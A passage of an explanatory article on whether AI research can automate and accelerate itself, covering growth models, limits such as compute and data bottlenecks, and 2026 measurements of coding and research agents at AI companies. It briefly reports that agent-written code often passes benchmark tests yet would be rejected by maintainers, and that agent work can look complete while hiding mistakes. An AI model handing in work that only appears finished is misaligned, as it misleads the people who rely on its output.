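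The same weights have a much larger effect on the future. With a fixed stock of chips, AI can multiply the researchers but not the computing power for their experiments. Doubling the researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, or a third of a doubling. More generally, if each doubling of efficiency leads to s doublings of research effort, the condition for acceleration becomes

r × s > 1

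The simplest model sets s to 1. If s is one third, r has to be above 3, and only a few published ranges extend that high. Researchers disagree about whether AI research depends on experiments this strongly.

### How much does a better model add to research?

The r estimates describe what would happen once AI did all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop was already strong enough while people still did much of the work. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They estimated these two effects separately.

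Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They measured how efficiency affects capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score from the previous section. Comparing models trained with different amounts of compute suggests that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Since r is 1, research effort would have to double with each 4.5-point gain for progress to continue at the same pace, and more than double for progress to accelerate. They put the threshold at about 15% more research effort for each point.

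For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues looked at a longer period to see how much research had actually responded. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in early 2025, studies had found no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff had by then reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

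In the condition above, 9% per point gives an s of about 0.6, and r × s is also about 0.6. The loop would amplify progress from other sources but wouldn't sustain acceleration by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. It also describes people's own work, and research depends on computing power as well as labour, so a company's total research effort would have risen by less.

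However, the average gain over 16 points may understate the most recent one, because the effect of AI on research appears to be growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, for instance, it would have been about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

They also describe how to estimate the response indirectly from what companies spend. Economic theory implies that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. AI labour's contribution to research then depends on the share of research spending that goes on inference compute for AI researchers and on γ, the exponent for trading better copies against more copies. To reach the threshold, inference would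 have to account for at least half of all research spending if γ is 0.3, the top of the range in the previous section, and practically all of it if γ is 0.15.

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on that share, but they think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. It may be rising quickly, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The calculation also assumes that AI companies know what each input is worth to them, which is doubtful in a field that changes this fast.

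### Better at more tasks, or cheaper at each task?

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, questioned the growth equation's assumption that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. If that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's model instead divides AI research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. AI can improve in *capability*, the share of tasks it can do at all, and in *efficiency*, the work it does per unit of inference compute on those tasks. Acceleration requires both to improve fast enough, since neither can replace the other.

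If only efficiency improves, the company gets a huge supply of AI labour for some tasks but still has to wait for people to do the others. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, an AI that could do half the tasks would raise research output at most about sixfold, no matter how many copies the company ran. If only capability improves, the AI can do more kinds of work, but the same amount of compute has to cover all of them, so each task gets less.

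To estimate how fast capability is improving, Tadepalli used METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 the horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more compute. If work is spread between short and long tasks as it is in the 96 tasks in METR's test that have human completion times, each doubling of the horizon would let AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.

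This gives a capability return of 3.45, well above the 1 that acceleration requires. The return on efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Any shortfall would therefore come from the cost of running AI researchers rather than from their capability.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values for all the uncertain inputs. The efficiency condition held in 56% of them, the capability condition in 85%, and both together in 49%. The 49% figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and the data are too weak for a precise probability. Tadepalli stresses that the figure isn't the chance of an intelligence explosion. The finding that efficiency is the tighter limit is more robust, because it held in 80% of the draws.

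The capability estimate rests on a big extrapolation, however. METR's tasks have clear specifications and measures of success, whereas AI research also involves deciding which questions are worth pursuing. If making those decisions isn't like doing a longer METR task, an AI with a longer time horizon might still be unable to make them. The model also leaves out compute for experiments, and including it might lower the estimates considerably. On the other hand, the model may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that people will always do some of the tasks and counts an AI with far better research judgement than any human only as an efficient worker.

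### Loops through chips and money

The models so far hold the supply of chips fixed. Over a longer period, better AI could help design chips and earn money to buy more of them. This loop could sustain itself even if software research alone couldn't, provided that it produced the extra inputs itself and didn't depend on people to supply them independently.

Suppose a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.8% improvement in software and a 0.3% improvement in chips, and a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.8% in chips and 0.3% in software. By itself, each field would see its gains shrink from 1% to 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on. But if both fields start with a 1% gain, each also improves the other, so their gains grow to 1.1% in the next round and 1.21% in the one after that.

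In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) worked out the general condition for such networks. They distinguish a technological loop, in which advances in one research sector help others, from an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth reached infinity within six years, assuming that AI had fully automated software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks quickly enough.

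The same mathematics applies to laboratories that learn from one another. Burtsev shows that every laboratory can have a reproduction number below 1 while the group has one above 1, because a discovery at one laboratory also improves research at the others. Measurements inside a single laboratory could therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for adding economic loops to the software loop. Acceleration requires the loops' contributions to total 1. With their 9% figure, the software loop contributes about 0.6, so the other loops would have to supply about 0.4. If spending extra income on training compute had to supply all of that 0.4, one more capability point would need to raise output by about 6%.

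That would be an extraordinary amount for the whole economy, though less so if "output" means the revenue of one AI company, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But the formula assumes that chips and other capital grow in proportion to income, whereas investors fund much of the spending because they expect future income. An industry can expand quickly on borrowed money even if its products don't yet earn enough to sustain the expansion. Loops through hardware are also slower than loops through software, because somebody has to build the factories, power supplies and data centres.

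### Why the models disagree

Part of the disagreement is about timing. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues' simulation produced an explosion within six years because it starts with fully automated software research. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop was still too weak because they looked at companies where people did much of the work. Both findings could be right, since a loop with an s of 0.6 today could have a higher s after AI takes over more of the research.

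The models also differ in what counts as research effort. Tadepalli estimated its growth from the number of staff, whereas Cunningham and colleagues included computing power. Most estimates of r measure how much less compute it takes to *train* a model of a given ability, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much less compute it takes to *use* one. Tadepalli's estimate relies mainly on efficiency in use. The two kinds of efficiency often improve together, but not necessarily.

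Even for one kind of efficiency, published rates of improvement vary widely. The estimates Tadepalli used run from 9% a year, which counts only improvements that help equally at every size of model, to more than threefold a year. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate as high as tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure in their calculation would roughly double r and lower the threshold from 15% more research effort per capability point to about 7%. The 9% per point they found would then be enough for acceleration. If efficiency at the largest scale has grown only 2.5-fold a year, which is another published estimate, the threshold rises to about 18%.

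For this reason Tadepalli considers the rate of efficiency progress the most important thing to measure. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

But that ranking holds only within a model that leaves out experimental compute and uses test scores to estimate the spread of automation. How strongly research effort responds to better AI (s) probably matters even more. The estimates above put s anywhere from one third to 1, and most of the models with the strongest acceleration set it to 1. Researchers can estimate r roughly from past data, but they can't use those data to determine how research effort will respond to AI models that take over tasks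 no earlier model could do. Cunningham and colleagues also regard this response as the hardest part of their condition to measure.

An AI company could estimate how much more capable models speed up research by randomly assigning models of different ability to otherwise similar teams and comparing how much research each team completes. It could also vary each team's labour and computing power to find out whether experiments limit progress. Such trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI labour. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both.

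## What could slow or stop the loop?

The loop accelerates when r × s > 1, where r is the return to software research and s is how strongly research effort responds to better software. Both could fall as the loop runs, so a loop that meets this condition today might not meet it next year.

A limit can keep the loop from accelerating AI progress, which then speeds up only when companies add people or chips. It can also slow the acceleration, stretching it over ten years instead of one, or lower the maximum capability AI can reach, so that fast progress ends early. The table sorts six limits by their main effect and shows whether running more sub-minds would help.

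| Limit | Main effect | Would more sub-minds help? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder to find | Slows the climb, or prevents acceleration if research effort can't keep pace | Yes, except with ideas that no copy can reach |
| Experiments need chips | Prevents acceleration if thinking can't replace experiments | Hardly, because sub-minds need chips too |
| Many improvements work best at large scale | Prevents acceleration without more chips | No |
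| Progress needs new data | Slows the climb | Somewhat, because copies can gather data in parallel |
| AI can't do part of the work | Lowers the ceiling until AI learns to do it | No |
| Physics and the nature of intelligence | Lowers the ceiling | Only against some of these limits, and only if the sub-minds differ |

### Ideas get harder to find

Tadepalli notes that AI research has already used up some of its easy gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

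The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from other fields. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, took about 18 times as many researchers by then as in the 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that people who predict an intelligence explosion assume, without enough support, that growth will keep accelerating.

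Genewein and colleagues reply that research effort can grow faster with AI. Training 18 times as many chip engineers took decades, but a company could start 20 times as many AI researchers within hours by taking chips away from other work. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, the company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after about 15 months.

That is a good reply to anyone who expects AI research to slow down as chip research would have done without new staff. It supports a self-sustaining loop less well, because most of the tenfold growth comes from buying more and better chips. With a fixed stock of chips, only the roughly threefold yearly gain in efficiency remains, and an 18-fold increase takes more than two and a half years. Software also improves faster than chips did, so its easy ideas may run out sooner.

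Counting researchers this way also assumes that any researcher could eventually find any idea. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, drop that assumption. They picture possible improvements as apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, while AI agents can reach only the low ones:

share of apples left = h × e^(−ax − py) + (1 − h) × e^(−py)

Here h is the share of apples that agents can reach, x and y are the amounts spent on agents and people, and a and p are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

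Cunningham and Shetty write that one agent can be as good as one human without two agents being as good as two humans. Suppose agents can reach only the lowest 40% of the apples on a tree. For each $1,000 spent, agents pick half of the low apples that are left, while people pick 10% of all the apples that are left. Agents working alone pick 20% of the apples for $1,000, 30% for $2,000 and 35% for $3,000, but never more than 40%. People working alone pick 10% for the first $1,000 and overtake the agents before the budget reaches $5,000. The first $1,000 of agent work replaces about $2,100 of human work, but the third replaces only about $700.

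In this model, research jumps ahead once with each new generation of agents, then returns to the human pace. The jumps may be hard to see because companies release models often and human discoveries can open up new work for agents. The loop can still sustain itself if the discoveries agents make help produce a more capable next generation, but only if enough discoveries lie just beyond the present generation's abilities.

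The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the record time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Muon, a training method invented by humans, cut the record by 21%, and developers of much larger models later adopted it. Two of the contributions made with AI cut the record by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

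METR (2026) then let agents work on the contest alone and compared their progress with what people would achieve for the same money. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to gain each further 1% of speed. The agents matched that rate only for the first $0 to $3,000 of spending, depending on the model. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* compares this with an estimated $250,000 of human work on the contest.

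These results fit the apple-picking model well, but they only show how far particular agents could get. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise, whereas GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The Decoder also points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, which were already out. Mathematics offers another reason not to treat the limit as fixed. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao describing AI as good at solving the easiest open problems. AI has since solved a harder one, proving that a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite values in finite time.

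More sub-minds would clear the low branches sooner, but copies of one model are all the same height. Reaching higher takes a better successor.

### Experiments need chips

A shortage of compute for experiments could stop the loop if thinking can't replace enough of them. Researchers with plenty of time to think can design better experiments, try ideas on small models and drop the weak ones early, but they still need some experiments to find out what works.

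The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily a company can substitute compute for researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. With a fixed stock of chips, adding researchers can increase research output without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a maximum if σ is below 1.

For example, suppose labour and experimental compute matter equally at the start, and AI then multiplies labour by 1,000. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and if σ is 0, it doesn't rise.

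Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried two ways of estimating σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers.

When Whitfill and Wu counted raw compute, they estimated σ at 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies had bought far more of it per researcher, as one would expect if the two can replace each other. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. Those models had grown so quickly that the price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages. A negative σ is impossible in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

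If σ is above 1, whether the loop explodes depends only on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, software research can explode only if ideas get *easier* to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant staff of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without any AI.

They don't choose between the two estimates, and neither value of σ deserves much confidence. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't have changed the answer, but it changed it completely, which is one point in favour of the pessimistic estimate. But that estimate also depends more on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments, which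 is the quantity the estimate is about. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs.

Small experiments offer a way around the shortage. If results from models a thousandth of the full size reliably carry over to full-size models, a company can run a thousand experiments for the price of one full-size experiment. This fixed advantage speeds up research but does not change the condition for an explosion. An AI that kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones could change that condition, because the supply of useful experiments would grow without new chips.

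How far that could go depends on whether good ideas follow a pattern. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham (2025), contrasts two extremes. If the value of every idea is an independent random draw, thinking can't pick out the good ones, and progress is only as fast as testing. If the ideas follow a hidden pattern, AI could learn it and test far fewer of them. AI research has some pattern, since companies routinely forecast a large model's performance from smaller ones. But METR notes that testing whether some changes to training work on the largest models may take millions of dollars of compute. Even in the NanoGPT contest, where a test run takes under two minutes, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most agent runs, although METR thinks its agents ran more experiments than they needed.

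Ho and Whitfill called in 2025 for experiments to settle the debate. A trial that varied teams' labour and compute would give a clear value of σ only if the teams differed greatly in these inputs. In the example above, doubling a team's labour raises its research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, a gap that noise could easily hide. Ten times the labour raises effort 4.6-fold at the higher σ and 1.8-fold at the lower, but a tenfold difference in labour is affordable only if AIs supply the labour.

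This limit is harder on a crowd of sub-minds than on one mind with better judgement, which might need fewer tests for each discovery.

### Many improvements work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the network design behind present language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Other changes, including the choice between two common rules for adjusting weights, seemed to help about equally at every size.

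This matters because estimates of r come from years in which training runs were growing quickly. Some of the apparent progress in algorithms may have helped only larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in the study, efficiency grew 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest. If research inputs triple each year, the faster rate gives an r of about 0.83 and the slower one about 0.37. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic for an AI company with a fixed stock of chips, because that stock would still be enormous.

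Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula for capability:

C = min(A, T) × T

In a simple model, capability is T × min(A, T), where A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Doubling T to 20 then raises capability to 400, whereas with the old algorithms it would have reached only 200.

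If new algorithms needed more computing power than existing ones, an automated laboratory with a fixed supply of chips would accumulate algorithms that it couldn't use or even test. Its models would improve in jumps whenever a new data centre opened, no matter how many sub-minds were doing the research.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the best reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs *because* runs were growing. They had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of a fixed amount of compute. An AI with a fixed number of chips would have a strong reason to look for them, and academic laboratories, which can't afford large runs, already do some of this work.

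There is decent evidence that algorithms can keep improving when compute doesn't grow. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by a factor of 700. That is about 2.5-fold a year for a fixed target, as fast as the gains Gundlach and colleagues found at the largest scale. Whether similar effort would work as well for the largest models is unknown, since nobody has held their compute fixed for long enough to find out.

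### Data and contact with the world

A model can learn only from the data it is given. Millidge argued in 2025 that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", meaning that models improved largely because companies trained them on better data. Better filtering of existing text probably gives only a one-time improvement. The exercises that companies use in later stages of training may be easier to keep improving, and AI could help design them.

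Other researchers interpret past progress differently. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease a data shortage rather than be limited by it.

The supply of new human writing grows more slowly than the largest models, and some forecasters expect companies to run out of suitable text within the decade. Genewein and colleagues describe several substitutes besides answers written by earlier models. Models can learn from millions of conversations with users or practise in simulations. DeepMind, for instance, trained its Adaptive Agent on a huge collection of automatically generated tasks, using a separate procedure to choose which ones were worth practising. Genewein and colleagues expect data shortages to slow progress rather than stop it, provided that data production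 can grow along with compute. However, making data uses chips that experiments and sub-minds also need.

An AI can get some information only from the physical world. Part of Bentley's objection to self-designing AI was that it would have to test itself exhaustively in the real world. According to Genewein and colleagues, thinking faster wouldn't remove the delay these tests cause, because chemical reactions take time, machines can move heavy objects only so fast, and nobody can precisely simulate a new organism or the weather for long.

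Choosing observations carefully can reduce the waiting. *You can't skip exploration*, a post on LessWrong, argues for seeking out observations that reveal something new instead of gathering data at random. Sub-minds can also make many observations at once and pool them. Neither method would shorten a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years.

But software research happens almost entirely inside computers, so the loop could run for a long time without much contact with the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful across the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could improve faster and faster at programming, mathematics and designing its own successors while medicine and manufacturing advanced at nearly their old pace. Bentley's objection is therefore stronger against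 sudden mastery of the physical world than against rapid progress in AI research.

### Growth spurts

If AI improves some parts of AI development but not others, progress can accelerate for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, of which $90 million goes on a process that AI can improve and $10 million on one it can't. AI halves the cost of the first process in six months, and each further halving takes two thirds as long as the one before.

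| Halving | Months it takes | Total cost afterwards | Monthly growth in overall efficiency |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 6.0 | $55.0 million | 10% |
| 2 | 4.0 | $32.5 million | 14% |
| 3 | 2.7 | $21.3 million | 17% |
| 4 | 1.8 | $15.6 million | 19% |
| 5 | 1.2 | $12.8 million | 18% |
| 6 | 0.8 | $11.4 million | 16% |
| 7 | 0.5 | $10.7 million | 13% |

The company's progress speeds up for more than a year. Then growth slows, even though AI is improving its own part of the work faster than ever, because that part now hardly affects the total. The cost of training can't fall below a tenth of its original level until someone improves the other process.

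A process can also reach its own limit. If the low-level programs that control the chips already use half of the chips' theoretical power, perfecting them can at most double the speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network. A company could easily mistake the larger gains for an acceleration of the whole loop.

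The same thing can happen with research tasks. In Tadepalli's model, an AI that can do half the tasks can raise output at most sixfold. That maximum rises to about 370 times the original output if the AI can do 90% of the tasks, and to more than 100,000 times at 99%. If tasks can't make up for each other at all, the maximums are only 2, 10 and 100 times. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies similar reasoning to fields from cancer treatment to software. He finds that AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

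The usual reply is that the maximum keeps rising as AI takes over more tasks, but it may rise more and more slowly because the last tasks could be the hardest, especially deciding which questions are worth asking. The evidence on whether AI can do this is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si and colleagues, in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones, and a 2026 study by Trehan and Chopra, which found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

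If a model can't do a task, running a million copies of it wouldn't help, because none of the copies could do the task either.

### Physical limits and the shape of intelligence

The laws of physics limit how much computing a given amount of matter can do. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter accepts that these laws probably rule out infinite computation in finite time. Any intelligence explosion would then be finite, but present computers are so far from the physical limits that reaching them would still transform the world.

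Hutter's more unusual argument is that intelligence may have a maximum even if computing power doesn't. A tic-tac-toe player who never makes a mistake can't improve, however fast the computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation, so players can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. Hutter had helped define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. The top score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody could build because it needs unlimited computation.

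An intelligence scale that ends at 1 seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Replacing each score I with 1/(1 − I) removes the upper limit, so that 0.9 becomes 10 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, but it doesn't make anyone more intelligent. Hutter gives two better reasons to be cautious about ruling out an explosion. A tiny advantage might decide who wins a contest, as a split second does in a race. And the maximum matters only if people are already close to it. Hutter doubts that they are, because nothing about the differences between worms, dogs and humans suggests that the progression ends with humans, but he accepts that they might be.

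The limit could instead lie in the concepts a model learns from people. Genewein and colleagues discuss this *abstraction barrier*, an idea from their co-author Alexander Lerchner. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. That seems right, but people also needed centuries of observation, which the imagined model doesn't have. If the barrier is real, the speed of experiments would limit how fast AIs could discover new concepts. Genewein and colleagues suggest that large groups of AIs might still far surpass human organisations even if no single member did.

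The writer Kevin Kelly questions whether intelligence has a single scale. In *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, an essay on his website The Technium, he pictures kinds of mind as a range of hills, where higher ground means a mind better suited to one kind of thinking. A mind that improves itself step by step may get stuck at the top of a low hill, because every small change from there makes it worse. It could be brilliant and still be unable to design the different kind of mind that would lead higher. Kelly also points out that a mind might build a smarter one that then fails to build a smarter one itself. This casts doubt on Good's assumption that a machine better than people at design can always produce a better designer.

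The loop only requires each successor to be better at AI research, even if there is no single scale for all intelligence, and that improvement could continue for a long time before reaching a local peak. Kelly suggests that a mind stuck at such a peak, unable to design a greater one, might still set up conditions in which a greater one evolves. Training already works somewhat like this, since people choose the network and the data but don't design the weights.

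Sub-minds of different kinds could help a system move past a design that no small change improves. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached its best agent partly through weaker ones that it had kept. A host system that kept a varied collection of minds could likewise reach better designs through weaker ones, whereas a billion copies of its current best mind would all start from the same design.

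## How far had the loop closed by late 2026?

By late 2026, AI agents wrote most of Anthropic's code, and at OpenAI they ran for several times as many hours as the researchers worked. Neither company had published a case of an AI system building its successor without people. People still chose the problems, came up with most of the important ideas and decided which results to use.

The published measurements cover four different things: how much agents do, how often they succeed, how much more research gets done, and how fast new models improve. Lines of code are easy to count but are only loosely connected to the loop. The growth models describe how fast AI models improve, but that speed also depends on everything else a company changes, such as how many chips it buys.

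### Code written and hours run

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

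Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their value. Favaro and Clark also cite the number of code changes recorded by GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects. That number rose from about one billion in all of 2025 to 275 million a week by mid-2026, a yearly rate 14 times as high, but few people would conclude that the world's programmers had become 14 times as useful.

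Agents also do work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude the company would probably have left the errors unfixed, so counting the fixes as four years of saved labour exaggerates how much they sped up research.

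According to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. In October, each researcher's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour days per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times, and over 10% ran at least 16.

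The median researcher's agents used $2,400 of computing a day in October at list prices, up from about $600 in mid-August. In July, OpenAI had reported a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used for coding inference. Both figures measure the resources the company puts into research, not the results.

OpenAI's September counts of agents running at once include both agents that researchers started and agents that other agents started. The second group are sub-minds in the full sense. The counts are therefore good evidence that AI research already involves many minds working at once, though often with a person in charge instead of the host system described in the speculation.

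### How often agents succeed

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates varied widely between kinds of work:

| Task | Success without human help |
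|---|---:|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving trained models | 25% |

OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over to agents. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If routine tasks make up 26% of their work, their overall success rate is 23%. If the routine share rises to 72%, the rate doubles to 46%, although the agents are no better at either kind of task. A change in tasks could also hide some of the agents' improvement, since OpenAI found in September that researchers were increasingly handing over longer and higher-level tasks.

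AI agents' work can look complete but contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. In March 2026, METR researchers found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Notes*.

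Anthropic's success rates look higher than OpenAI's. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave Claude Code, success reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. But Anthropic counted coding sessions, in which a person can add instructions along the way. Another Claude model judged whether the sessions had gone well. OpenAI counted tasks that agents finished alone, so the gap doesn't mean that Anthropic's agents were better.

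Agents do best when someone has fixed the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold, so the model is clearly better than a person at this kind of task. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't get 52 times faster.

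### Who decides what to try?

An AI that designs its successor has to choose experiments as well as run them. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and suggested a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. It chose Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

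These were moments when the person was known to have chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the person's next step was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. If that 20% holds for Mythos Preview, it would make better choices than researchers overall only if they chose badly at more than about two thirds of decision points like these. The improvement from one model to the next is more informative than the 64%.

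Anthropic's most impressive example is an April 2026 project on *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one reliably. The score is the share of the gap a method closes between a floor, the weak supervisor's own performance, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half of the gap.

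Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in around a week. A group of Claude agents, working in parallel and sharing their findings, recovered 97% over a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. That is about ten times as many hours as the two researchers had, if they worked ordinary weeks. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

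Favaro and Clark call this an open-ended research project. A group led by Peter Kirgis and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton classes it as a task that a program can check, because the agents had a score to raise. Both descriptions are fair, but the second better explains why the agents did so well. They could test many ideas at once and immediately see which had worked, and teams of agents do best under those conditions.

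OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas in its recent models had come from. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), they credited people with all the core ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some researchers who worked on pretraining, the main stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but started working well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training and for safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

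These recollections come from a few people but are among the most direct evidence about redesign, because they concern the ideas behind an actual successor. By November, an AI working with a person had contributed to those ideas in one part of the process. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

### Two questions that agents couldn't answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research with no score to optimize. The team gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They then asked the researchers who wrote each paper to grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*. The agent can't look up the answer because the papers aren't public yet,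 and the graders have spent months on the same question.

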